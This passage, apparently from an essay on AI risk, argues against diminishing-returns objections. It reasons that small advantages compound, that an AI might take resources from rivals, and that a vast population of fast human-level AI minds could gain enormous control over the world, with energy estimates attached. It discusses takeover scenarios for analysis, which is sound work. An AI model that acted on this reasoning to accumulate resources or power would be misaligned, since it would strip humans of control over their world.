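Small advantages can also add up. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* criticizes arguments from diminishing returns for ignoring both this effect and the extra resources an AI might acquire. For example, a player who wins 57 per cent of single games will win a 101-game match about 92 per cent of the time. If the winner of each contest also takes some of the loser's resources, the advantage can grow even faster.

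Control over the world could grow enormously even if no mind could think better than a bright human. In reply to Heninger and Johnson, one reader imagines an AI that does the work of 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people, each running at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies. Such a system would do about 120,000 times as much thinking as everyone alive today, or more than three centuries' worth of humanity's thought in a day. It would still have to wait for cells to grow, as Kelly insists, but it could run a vast number of experiments at once.

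Nobody could run that system on present resources. If each mind used as much energy per thought as a human brain, the thinking alone would take about 20,000 terawatts, roughly a thousand times humanity's present energy use. A version with only a hundred million such minds is easier to imagine. It would do as much thinking as 10 billion people and use about 0.2 terawatts, or 1 per cent of humanity's present energy use. Cannell's estimates suggest that computer chips in 2021 would have needed about thirty times as much power to do the same amount of thinking.

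The Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight, more than 8,000 times what people use, and even the full system would need only about an eighth of that sunlight. Collecting that much would be an enormous engineering project, and much of life on Earth depends on the same sunlight. Still, even if the best possible thinker were no cleverer than a talented human, a civilization of such thinkers could become far more powerful than today's.
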